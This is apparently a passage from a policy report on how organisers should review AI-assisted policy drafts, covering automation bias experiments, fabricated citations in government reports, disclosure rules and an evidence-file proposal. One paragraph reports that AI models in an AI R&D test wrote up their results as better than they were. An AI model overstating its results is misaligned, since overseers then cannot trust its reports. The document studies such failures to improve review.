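Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that predates current AI systems. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

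More recent experiments use real language models. In the one most like reviewing a draft, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 replies contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, which summarises the 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. That is a detection rate of 25 to 35 per cent, close to the *BMJ* reviewers' rate. The study had no human-written drafts for comparison, so the doctors might have missed just as much in a colleague's reply.

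*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that comes closer to isolating the effect of wrong advice. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got sound suggestions throughout and scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning. The other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 per cent. Because their other three suggestions were sound, a wrong suggestion probably lowered the score on its case by more than the average difference between the groups.

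All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but this evidently did not fully protect them from errors. Every participant had the same training and the same amount of time, so the trial can't show whether the training helped or whether more time would have. There is little direct evidence on time pressure. In the study by Cole and colleagues, people who spent longer found somewhat more discrepancies, but this may be because more careful readers chose to spend longer.

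Explanations have been easier to test. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | How often GPT-4 was right | How often radiologists followed wrong advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI |
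|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points, possibly chance |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 63–80% | +2.5 points, possibly chance |
| Step-by-step reasoning that ends in a diagnosis | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too soon. Perhaps a list of alternatives looks as though someone has already weighed them. A policy draft that lists five options with a sentence or two on each could give the same impression.

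Step-by-step reasoning did best, partly because GPT-4 was more often right in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model performed the same in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format, and they include radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided.

Even if the advantage is real, the radiologists could check each step against the scan, while a reviewer who reads a well-reasoned paragraph about evictions without access to the evaluation behind it has nothing to check it against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong answers. *For the record*, a review of voice technology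 in health care, reports that human review of machine-transcribed medical notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Reviewers can often compare such notes with a recording or their own memory of the appointment, but omissions were still hard to spot.

Another approach is for the system to withhold its output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians who saw only the more confident predictions suffered less from bad advice but missed more conditions that were present. Gaps in a policy draft could mislead in a similar way if readers assume there was nothing to report.

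The size of automation bias in ordinary professional work is uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it mostly in experiments with online workers who had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something similar to their real job. The later trials with doctors suggest that expertise is not enough to prevent the bias, but they used written cases with no patient at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

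GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also far behind current models, but this matters less than it would in a test of the models because these trials measure how people respond to a wrong answer. If anything, people have more reason to stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

### From medical journals to policy reports

Nearly all the reviewers in these experiments were medical referees reading a paper about one trial. Policy reviewers read longer drafts that draw on many kinds of evidence, and their task is usually to improve the draft rather than recommend whether to accept it. A detection rate of 30 per cent also depends on how hard the experimenters made the errors to find.

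The finding that one reviewer misses most errors should still apply to policy analysis. It holds for several journals, for contradictions that nobody planted, and for job applicants checking their own code. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real trial papers, so the misses are not explained by planted errors being artificial. Reviewers of a longer draft also have less attention to give each page.

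The preference for expected results should also carry over to policy review, perhaps more strongly, because officials often work for a minister who has already announced the policy, while a medical referee may have only a mild hope that a treatment works.

These experiments measured how often reviewers found errors in methods, results and reasoning, so we can't use them to estimate how often reviewers find a fabricated reference or an unsupported citation. One discouraging hint comes from researchers who looked up the registration numbers of clinical trials in journal abstracts and found 215 that did not exist, including some in *The Lancet* and the *BMJ*. Very likely no editor or reviewer had tried to open the registry entries.

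The imaginary economist in the first section caught all eight of the housing draft's reasoning errors, which now looks unrealistic. At the *BMJ* rate, she would find two or three. Without opening the sources or running the code, she would find few or none of the other twelve errors, so her overall detection rate would be closer to 12 per cent than 40 per cent.

The automation experiments apply more directly to the analysts than to the reviewer. Like the doctors, an analyst who asks an AI system to summarize the evaluations has a fluent answer and a deadline. The reviewer receives the text later, under the ministry's name, and may reasonably assume someone has checked it. Cole and colleagues describe the same problem in journals, where editors assume readers will look for discrepancies and readers assume the editors already have. The ministry can avoid this by recording who opened each source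 and giving the reviewer that record with the draft.

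## The errors found in AI-assisted policy reports

False references turned up in official documents from Australia, Canada, the United States, South Africa and the European Union in 2025 and 2026. The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released much of the correspondence under its freedom of information law. The emails and letters show who checked the report before it came out, information that is mostly missing from news stories about the other cases.

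### Deloitte's report for the Australian employment department

In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. Part of the job was to compare the system's code with the law. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. The contract was worth about $290,000, according to Fortune (2025).

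Three days before that date, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the footnotes. The list, in emails that DEWR later released, has 12 items, nine of them about broken links. Most of the nine addresses contained a stray space, but three links led to a "page not found" error. So someone in the department clicked on links shortly before the deadline and treated the dead ones as formatting issues. Dead links are often just typing mistakes or pages that have moved, but they can also be the first sign that a source never existed.

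Even a thorough check of the links would have missed the worst references, because those references had no links. On five pages, the final report cites the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford for a 2021 book on the rule of law in the welfare state that she never wrote.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted errors in the report and alerted the media. On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* wrote to the department. The query, which DEWR has also released, lists a second invented book attributed to Burton Crawford and an invented law journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams. Burton Crawford had confirmed that neither book existed, though she had published blog posts with similar titles.

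The fourth item on the journalist's list was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under a false title. Deloitte had used it to justify a modular design for the software. According to the journalist, Carney's article argues against excessive conditions on welfare, which makes the citation unsupported as well as garbled.

Five days later the journalist wrote again about a court case. Deloitte had quoted a judge on what officials must establish before they claim a debt. The judge's orders don't contain that passage, or the paragraphs 25 and 26 that Deloitte cited for it. Deloitte cited paragraph 30 for a second quotation, which was genuine but came from paragraph 9. In three places Deloitte gave the case number of an unrelated migration case. Anyone who looked up that number would have found a real judgment, just as a search of the housing pilot's results for "18 per cent" would have found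 a real figure.

Deloitte explained in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September that it had used an AI tool, with DEWR's consent, to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, it had also used AI for two jobs that it described as publishing tasks. One was to shorten an existing summary of the court case. The other was to "complete and format" the citations to a style guide, for which the team supplied its full source list and the draft citations.

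It is a little puzzling that reformatting references produced books nobody had written, since it should leave titles unchanged. The instruction to "complete" the references may be the cause, because a language model given a half-written reference can easily invent the rest. Either way, the errors entered during a step that looked clerical, after the analysts had finished their analysis. Experts who review a draft before such a step cannot catch the errors it adds. If the housing ministry uses an AI tool to tidy its footnotes, it should do so before sending the draft to reviewers, or have someone check the footnotes again afterwards.

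Deloitte has given two accounts of its own checking. In the September letter it wrote that everyone on the team had been trained in using AI, including the need to compare output with sources, and that the team's review had corrected some errors but not all. In an October letter to the department's secretary, its chief executive apologised to the department and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). It is unclear from the two letters whether the team carried out the checks but missed errors, which would call for a better method, or skipped the checks, which would call for someone to enforce them.

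The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The department also complained that nobody had told it AI was the cause of the errors, although Deloitte had told the Department of Finance otherwise. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a full review of the report. The firm corrected the references and the case summary, and wrote that its findings and recommendations had not changed.

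The department published the corrected version on 3 October 2025. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced it on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections. These were needed even though Deloitte had carried out the earlier review under close public attention, with money and its reputation at stake.

### False references in other official documents

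In May 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page report on its health workforce, which Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for nearly $1.6 million. Six months later the Independent, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that did not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Some of the invented papers were attributed to real researchers, including people who said they had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor credited with one of them, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

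Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report, only to "support a small number of research citations". It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations. Outsiders cannot easily assess whether the recommendations hold, because the Independent found that the report drew on made-up papers for conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. If a figure came from an invented paper, the analysts need another source for it, and a different figure could change the result. If the figure came from elsewhere and the tool merely attached a false reference, the result may be fine. Only a record of where each input came from could show which happened. An education report in the province also had false references.

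On 22 May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., issued the *Make Our Children Healthy Again* assessment. A week later the news outlet NOTUS reported that at least seven of its citations were faulty. Four were to papers that did not exist and three misrepresented real ones. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", the same phrase the Australian official had used to explain dead links.

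Nobody in the government admitted to using AI, but the indirect evidence for it is fairly strong. The *Washington Post* found web addresses in the footnotes that contained a piece of text known to appear in ChatGPT's output. The invented references were also correctly formatted, named reputable journals, and had realistic identifiers.

Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared the original text with the corrected version. The comparison is useful because it shows what a fabricated reference can hide:

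| Sentence in the first version | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| About 20–25 per cent of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20 per cent depressive symptoms | A real source, with figures of 21 and 17 per cent |
| An estimated 25–40 per cent of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | A statement that there is evidence of overprescription of one type of drug, without any figures |
| Advertising of antidepressants for teenagers leads parents to make inappropriate requests | A more general statement about advertising and psychiatric drugs, with a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |

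The first sentence was roughly right, although its source did not exist. The second contained a number that the authors evidently could not support when they had to find a real paper. The pulmonologist they had named as the author told NOTUS that the claim was an overgeneralisation of his research. The third was kept only in a vaguer form, supported by old data. A reviewer who finds a fabricated reference therefore still has to check whether the sentence is true, because replacing the footnote doesn't establish that.

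In 2026 false citations became an issue in court. That June the US health department changed the rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and required every grantee to teach "body literacy". Its notices cited seven articles in support. HealthDay (2026) reports that two appeared to be invented and three more were not in the journals the notices named.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) explains how the errors were found. Two counties and two health organisations had sued the department in July, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, checked all seven citations and reported the results in a sworn declaration. For the three misplaced articles, she found similarly titled work by the same authors in other journals. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, though the department had cited it on how adolescents make decisions.

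On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the changes while the case continues, calling them "likely arbitrary and capricious". He only partly sided with the grantees, according to Education Week (2026), and the false citations were one of several problems. The opinion described the citations as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is the court's inference rather than an admission by the department.

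Crosscheck points out that these citations appeared where the department's staff needed evidence that was scarce or did not exist. By law, most of the programme's money must go to approaches that rigorous studies have already proved effective, but the department conceded in its notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy. A reviewer with little time might start with claims that the writers were under pressure to support with a citation.

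The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had more expert help than most. It published its annual threat report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, in October 2025 and another report in November. In the October report, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) thank several outside groups for "valuable feedback and validation", including the network of teams that respond to cyber incidents in EU countries. They also thank the EU's aviation safety agency and information-sharing centres for finance, rail and cities for their comments.

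Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, then read the two reports and became suspicious. Some passages seemed inconclusive, and many of the footnote links they clicked did not work. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which relies on *Der Spiegel*. One supposed Microsoft web address contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, so a real Microsoft page would be very unlikely to have that address.

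ENISA took responsibility and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". As at Deloitte, most people would think this use too trivial to review. In the log at the end of the corrected threat report, the two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, are both "References edited". Someone who relied on the original cannot tell from the log which footnotes changed or whether any claim lost its support.

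At least 6 of the 67 references in the South African government's draft policy on AI were false.

### Who caught the errors

In every case where the finder is known, an outsider found the errors using a simple method. Rudge knew the literature on welfare law. NOTUS and the Independent looked up papers and asked the people named as their authors. Talmor searched for seven articles, and the German researchers clicked on links. None of them needed the underlying data or special software, and a research assistant could have done most of the work.

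A supposed author's denial leaves very little doubt that a citation is false. A catalogue search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the catalogue may be incomplete. Burton Crawford could say at once that she had not written two books attributed to her, and Tomblin Murphy that she had not written a paper with the colleagues listed as her co-authors.

Official reviewers probably catch some of these errors before publication. When a reviewer finds a fabricated reference in a draft, the authors delete it and the error is never reported, so the public cases are by definition ones in which review failed or did not take place. Deloitte says its team corrected some AI errors before publication, and other organisations have presumably done the same. The public cases show that false references can get past a consultancy's internal checks and a long list of expert commentators, but not how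 many reports reviewers have corrected.

Relying on outsiders to find errors is risky because they choose what to look at. The children's health assessment was highly controversial, and its errors became public in a week. Errors in the Australian report took about seven weeks to become public, and those in the Newfoundland report took six months. Talmor had clients who stood to lose their grants. An uncontroversial housing report may go unchecked for years while other ministries copy its figures.

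### Why invented references dominate the known cases

Almost all the errors found in these cases concern references and quotations, and most belong to the two citation-related types among the seven in the first section. A few numbers are doubtful, such as the asthma estimate. No one found dropped rows in a dataset or an important study missing from a report.

False references may be reported more often than other errors simply because they are easier to prove, though AI systems may also be worse at references than at other tasks. Anyone can show that a book does not exist, usually within an hour, and nobody can defend the citation afterwards. To show that a report misreads a real article, a critic has to get the article, read it and compare it with the claim, and the report's writers may then answer that they meant something slightly different. An editor choosing between the two stories will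 prefer the one about the nonexistent book.

The errors that become public are a biased sample of those in the reports, because some types are much easier to find and prove. This selection effect can be strong. Suppose the housing report contains 4 fabricated references and 16 unsupported citations. A journalist finds three-quarters of the fabricated references but only one in eight of the unsupported citations, so she reports 3 fabricated references and 2 unsupported citations. Her readers will think that 60 per cent of the citation errors are fabrications, when the true share is 20 per cent.

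In general, the ratio of the two types in a news story equals their true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their detection rates. Here that is 4/16 × 6, or 3 to 2. NOTUS found 4 invented papers and 3 misrepresented ones. If its reporters were also six times as likely to catch an invented paper, the assessment would have contained about 18 misrepresented papers for every 4 invented ones. The six is a made-up figure, and nobody has measured the real one. The published ratio is right only if a critic is equally good at finding both types, which seems unlikely.

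Some of the misreadings came to light because the references were also wrong, which suggests that others remain hidden. Carney's article drew attention because it was cited under the wrong title. In the American grant notices, the references led nowhere, so the plaintiffs looked for the real articles and found that they were about something else. If the department had named the right journals, Talmor would have found the articles there. She might still have read them, since her clients were in court, but a busy reviewer usually moves on after finding that a reference is correct. Nobody challenged the other two citations in the notices, but they may not support the claims either.

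Official checks can have the same blind spot. After the scandal, DEWR's staff went through Deloitte's references one at a time and marked each as "accurate" or as needing review. They were careful enough to notice that a Senate report was attributed to the wrong committee, that a newspaper article was dated 12 days too early, and that the first names of two accounting scholars, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles, had been swapped. But their table has columns only for the reference, the finding, notes and a link. It has no column for the sentence that the reference is supposed to support, so a correctly cited article would be marked "accurate" even if Deloitte had misread it.

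Outsiders cannot find some kinds of error. The most substantial use of AI in the Australian project was the analysis of the department's code, and Deloitte's list of corrections includes nothing from it. The analysis may have been sound, but the lack of public complaints about it is weak evidence either way. Rudge and the journalist could look for a book in a library, but they could not run the department's software.

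### Error rates and what they leave out

Four of the documents allow a rough calculation of how many references were bad.

| Document | References | Known to be bad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grant notices on body literacy | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | 67 | at least 6 | at least 9% |
| ENISA report | 492 | 26 | 5% |
| US children's health assessment | 522 | at least 7 | at least 1% |

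The last figure is probably the least reliable. HealthDay reports that at least 21 footnote links in the assessment were dead, and some of these may have pointed to more invented papers or to pages that had moved. The rows differ partly because some reports were checked more thoroughly than others. Talmor examined every citation in her short list, while journalists examining 522 footnotes may stop once they have found enough errors for a story.

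These figures are not error rates for an AI system, because people wrote parts of the documents and nobody has published a record of which references an AI tool supplied or altered. The documents became known because they had errors, so a typical report probably has fewer. An organiser can use the table to estimate a bad case. With 100 references, the housing report would have about 5 wrong ones at ENISA's rate and 9 at South Africa's.

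The models have also changed. Deloitte's tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now outdated. Current systems can search the web and open a paper before citing it, which should make fabricated references rarer, but they can still misread the paper. If fabrications decline while misreadings persist, the number of scandals will fall faster than the number of errors, and reviewers will lose the broken references that led people to some of the misreadings described above.

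This also means that an error rate from one ministry may be of little use to another. Summarizing six attached evaluations is a different task from finding support for a sentence the analyst has already written. The second task invites the system to supply a citation even if no good one exists. To know how often its own drafts contain fabricated references or unsupported citations, a ministry will have to count them separately for each way its analysts use AI.

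Tests of 2026 models have found two other problems that matter for policy analysis and that checking references would not reveal. One is that models overstate their results. Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments and asked them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

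The other problem is an unreported gap in the work, which could damage the housing report more than a fabricated reference. Suppose the analysts give an AI system all six evaluations of rent subsidies, but it cannot open the one that found that landlords raised rents, because that file is a scan. It summarises the other five and does not mention the sixth. Every reference in the draft is real and every citation may be accurate, but the finding about rents is missing. A reviewer who knows the field might remember the sixth evaluation. Anyone else would need to compare the list of files the analysts supplied with the list of files the system read.

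## What authors should disclose and hand to reviewers

The organiser of a review has most influence over the authors before the review starts, because she can refuse to send the draft out. Once the reviewers' comments are in and the publication date is close, authors will probably not supply a missing record. The first step is therefore to decide what they must hand over with the draft. Several organisations have written rules on this since AI-assisted drafting became common.

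### The rules so far

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set some of the strictest rules on AI use for GEO-7, the latest edition of its *Global Environment Outlook*. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the IPCC has not endorsed, describes the rules. Experts had to draft all the text and graphics themselves and could not put machine-generated text into a manuscript. Any use of generative AI had to be approved by UNEP beforehand and disclosed in the publication.

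The IPCC's rules for its cities report are more detailed. An October 2025 guidance note has a seven-page table that groups possible uses by task and colour-codes them as permitted, needing caution or prohibited. Authors may use AI to help with searching, translating and organising datasets if they document and verify the results. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must complete an AI usage declaration, and support staff check everything authors submit for AI use and plagiarism.

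The scientists who lead the working groups wrote this note with their support staff, so it lacks the authority of a procedure that governments have agreed. In February 2026 the IPCC held a workshop on assessment methods, partly to recommend how its authors should use AI. The leaders of the cities report planned to adopt what they could from the workshop while the report was still in progress. Such recommendations are not binding by themselves. The IPCC (2026) stresses that a parallel workshop on Indigenous and local knowledge produced "recommendations, not decisions", which author teams, support staff or governments would have to take up.

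Governments had a chance to do so in March 2026, when AI was one of twelve topics proposed for the review of IPCC procedures, but they postponed the review. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil asked for guidelines on AI, Russia said authors should not treat it as an authoritative source, and Iraq wanted to use it to save time.

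The National Academies Press has a much looser rule. It discloses generative AI when the tool makes "a substantive contribution" to a product, and it leaves final decisions to qualified people. Producers of systematic reviews have guidance called RAISE (Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). In a 2025 joint statement, Cochrane and three similar organisations backed its aims, held review authors responsible for the result, and asked them to report any use of AI to make or suggest a judgment.

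Disclosure rules that depend on words like "substantive" and "judgment" would probably have missed the errors in the previous section. Deloitte and ENISA both regarded their AI use as minor editing or formatting, so neither would have seen much to disclose. The IPCC's note is better because it lists text refinement among its tasks, so an author who wants to polish a paragraph has to look up the rule.

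Governments that buy reports can set conditions in the contract. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses on suppliers' use of AI. Such a clause should cover every tool that alters the text, including formatting tools, up to the day of delivery.

### Banning AI drafting

An organiser can ban AI drafting, require authors to disclose it, or require evidence for each claim whatever tool was used. The organiser can combine these approaches, but they take different amounts of work and fail in different ways.

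The best argument for a ban is that people learn a subject by writing about it. An analyst who writes the paragraph on evictions herself will usually open the evaluations first, and may notice that two of them disagree. In a related point, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that part of the IPCC's value lies in the discussions through which hundreds of researchers reach a shared understanding. A machine that wrote the same text would not produce that understanding.

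A ban is hard to enforce, though. The obvious tool is a detector, which estimates from a passage's wording whether a machine wrote it. Early detectors were poor. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people wrote for an English test. The detectors labelled an average of about 61 per cent of these essays as machine-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Newer products are much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while others did worse.

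Even a good detector produces false accusations when most of the text it screens was written by people. Suppose a ministry bans AI drafting and screens 1,000 passages a year, of which 100 are machine-written. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will flag 90 machine-written passages and 18 human ones, so one accusation in six would be false.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only who wrote a passage, not whether it is true. An analyst can rewrite an AI system's summary in her own words and keep its mistakes. A ban on AI drafting would also still allow AI search, and a search tool that misses one evaluation of rent subsidies may do more damage than a tool that polishes a sentence.

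A ban also burdens non-native speakers of English more than other authors. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which they needed 91 per cent more time to read papers and 51 per cent more to write them. A ban takes a useful tool away from these authors, and they are the ones a weak detector is most likely to wrongly flag for using it.

### Requiring disclosure

Disclosure takes authors a few minutes. It makes someone answerable for how the team used AI, and it can show reviewers which parts of a draft need more checking.

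Many authors don't comply with disclosure rules. The American Association for Cancer Research, which requires authors to disclose AI use in journal submissions, screened its 2024 submissions with a detector. In *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*, Naddaf (2025) reported for *Nature* that about 23 per cent of abstracts contained text that was probably machine-written, yet fewer than 25 per cent of authors disclosed their use of AI. The first figure depends on the detector, but the gap seems too large for detector errors to explain fully.

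Some of these authors may have forgotten, or thought that editing did not count. Others have a reason to keep quiet. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments on a range of jobs and found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. If reviewers react the same way, they will be harder on a draft from an analyst who disclosed using AI than on an identical draft from a colleague who said nothing.

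Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If every chapter of a report carries the line "we used AI for editing and literature search", a reviewer learns nothing about where to look. A single declaration for a whole IPCC chapter already has this problem, because the chapters are so long.

An organiser could list the tasks AI might be used for (searching, summarising, translating, calculating, coding, drafting, editing and formatting references) and require a yes or no for each, so that nobody has to decide which uses are substantive. The organiser could also ask, "Did any software change the text, numbers or references after a person last compared them with the sources?" That question would have been useful in the Deloitte case. Questions about tasks should stay relevant longer than questions about products. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible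 use of generative AI in research* (2026) reached a fourth version in October 2026, and the introduction now covers agents that plan and carry out work with some autonomy.

### Requiring an evidence file

Authors must give reviewers an evidence file that links each claim, number and figure to its source, data or code, and shows where AI was used. This applies whether they used an AI system, a research assistant or neither. Nobody has to prove who wrote a sentence, and the file is just as useful for catching mistakes that people make on their own.

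The IPCC has a partial model for this. For the seventh assessment, its data task group recommends archiving the final dataset behind every figure in the IPCC's reports, with a record of where the data came from. The advice does not cover numbers in the text, which can be just as important.

The file needs a row for every number, quotation and cited statement, and for any other statement that a recommendation depends on. The table shows one completed row, with an invented claim and source. The source is the evaluation that the housing analysts originally left out.

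| Field | What authors enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | A row number, and the page and sentence in the draft | Row 47, page 21, second sentence |
| **Claim** | The exact wording in the draft | "In an earlier scheme, landlords captured about 30 per cent of the subsidy through higher rents." |
| **Basis** | Published finding, own data, calculation or judgment | Published finding and a calculation |
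| **Source** | The full reference and a saved copy or stable link | A city housing office's 2019 evaluation, saved as 47.pdf |
| **Place in the source** | Page, table, row and column, or paragraph | Page 34, rent table, row "subsidised flats", column "12 months" |
| **What the source contains** | The passage or figure, copied without changes | "Rents rose by €42 a month more than in comparable flats." |
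| **Working** | The calculation, or the script and its version | €42 ÷ €140 monthly subsidy = 0.30 |
| **Limits** | Range, population and period, and anything that weakens the claim | One city with few empty flats, followed for one year; range 18 to 42 per cent |
| **Importance** | Which conclusion would change if the claim were wrong | The benefit to tenants: at 30 per cent, they keep €105 of each €150 |
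| **AI use** | The system, date and task, with its output saved | A named system found the evaluation and drafted the sentence on 3 March; output saved as 47-ai.txt |
| **Person responsible** | Who opened the source, when, and what they changed | Analyst A read pages 28–40 on 5 March and replaced "most of the subsidy" with "about 30 per cent" |
| **Later changes** | Any edit to the claim or reference since that check | None |

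Authors should give the exact place in the source because 18 per cent can be a real figure from the wrong row. They should save the AI system's output because, as the IPCC briefing points out, the same query may give a different result later, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then. The last field covers software that tidies the references after everyone has finished checking.

If the basis is a judgment, the row should name the person who made it and give their reasons. A reviewer can't assess "We expect most landlords to accept subsidised tenants" without knowing whether it came from interviews with landlords or from a guess in a meeting.

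A table of claims cannot show what is missing from the draft, so the file also needs a cover sheet. It should list the searches the authors ran and the studies they excluded, with reasons. It should also list the documents supplied for each AI task and the ones the system opened, which would expose the unreadable scan in the housing example. Finally, it should give the number of rows in each dataset before and after cleaning, so that a reviewer who sees a drop from 52,000 households to 40,000 can ask why.

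Sometimes authors can't hand over everything. If a journal's licence forbids sharing copies, they can provide a link and a page number instead. Reviewers may also need supervised access to household records. In such cases, the row should explain how to get access.

The main objection is the work needed to compile the file. If the housing report has 150 such claims and each row takes six minutes while the source is already open, the file takes 15 hours. Reconstructing it after the draft is finished would take much longer, so the organiser should announce the requirement when the project starts. At the same rate, one row for each of the 60,000 references in the IPCC's sixth assessment would take 6,000 hours, or under nine hours for each of the roughly 700 authors. A small team with a week to advise a minister could limit the file to numbers and to claims that the recommendation depends on.

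A more serious weakness is that an AI system can fill in the file as easily as it wrote the draft, and can include quotations that the sources do not contain. A complete file therefore proves little until someone checks it against the saved copies. But a reviewer can expose a false row much faster than a false footnote, because the row gives the page and the supposed wording. Each row also names a person who claims to have read the passage, and most analysts will hesitate to sign for a document they have never opened.

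On balance, review should start only when authors have supplied the evidence file, which should include a field disclosing AI use. A narrow ban on AI use can still make sense for the recommendation and for statements of certainty, where readers want to know which person made the judgment. Reviewers who check sources need the AI field from the start. The organiser could withhold it from those who judge the argument until they have sent their first comments, to guard against the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured.

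### Authors who check instead of write

The person named in each row may soon do little of the writing. Buck and colleagues use four thought experiments, which are not forecasts, to describe how AI could change the work of IPCC authors by about 2030. The scenarios vary in whether society accepts or resists AI, and in whether AI is a tool that people direct or an agent that works by itself.

If people accept autonomous agents, the agents search the literature, update draft chapters and log what they did, while the author manages them and verifies their work. If people trust AI but keep directing it themselves, outsiders can use it to produce rival "shadow" versions of a report from the same literature. Authors then become adjudicators who have to justify each point where they differ from an AI that the public considers less biased. Buck and colleagues wonder whether chapter teams should produce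 their own shadow version to argue against, but admit that this could be demoralising.

The other two scenarios involve resistance. If people are wary of AI and use it only as a tool, authors keep writing by hand as the literature piles up, even though they know software could help. If the public turns against highly automated AI, researchers avoid it to protect their reputations, and author teams split over it. Critics run AI detectors on IPCC reports to discredit them, and authors who are used to opaque software struggle to document what they did.

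Buck and colleagues expect the IPCC to stay somewhere between banning AI and requiring it, and they want an approach that would work in any of these cases. An evidence file comes fairly close, because verifiers need one to do their job, adjudicators can use it to defend a conclusion, and a chapter team wrongly flagged by an AI detector can use it to show who read what. It would not settle whether the IPCC should use AI at all.

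It also does not guarantee that the verifier understands the draft. The experiments on automation bias suggest that someone who has to approve 150 fluent rows may start signing them unread. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to test understanding directly. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the conference's programme committee, argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work.

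Submissions have roughly doubled despite the requirement, from about 800 at earlier editions to 1,665 on the conference's public list in November 2026, though there might have been more without it. An author can also read out an explanation that an AI system wrote. Live questions are harder to prepare for, and a ministry with one report to review can arrange them more easily than a conference with 1,665 papers.

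For the housing report, the organiser could spend half an hour with the analysts before sending out the draft. She might pick three rows from the evidence file and ask the person named in each what the source measured and what questions it left unanswered. Anyone who had read the evaluation of late rent payments would know that it did not measure homelessness. She could also ask why the cost estimate uses 40,000 households and what would make it too low. The analysts should be free to answer in the language they speak best and to look things up, because she is testing their knowledge of the evidence, not how well they perform.

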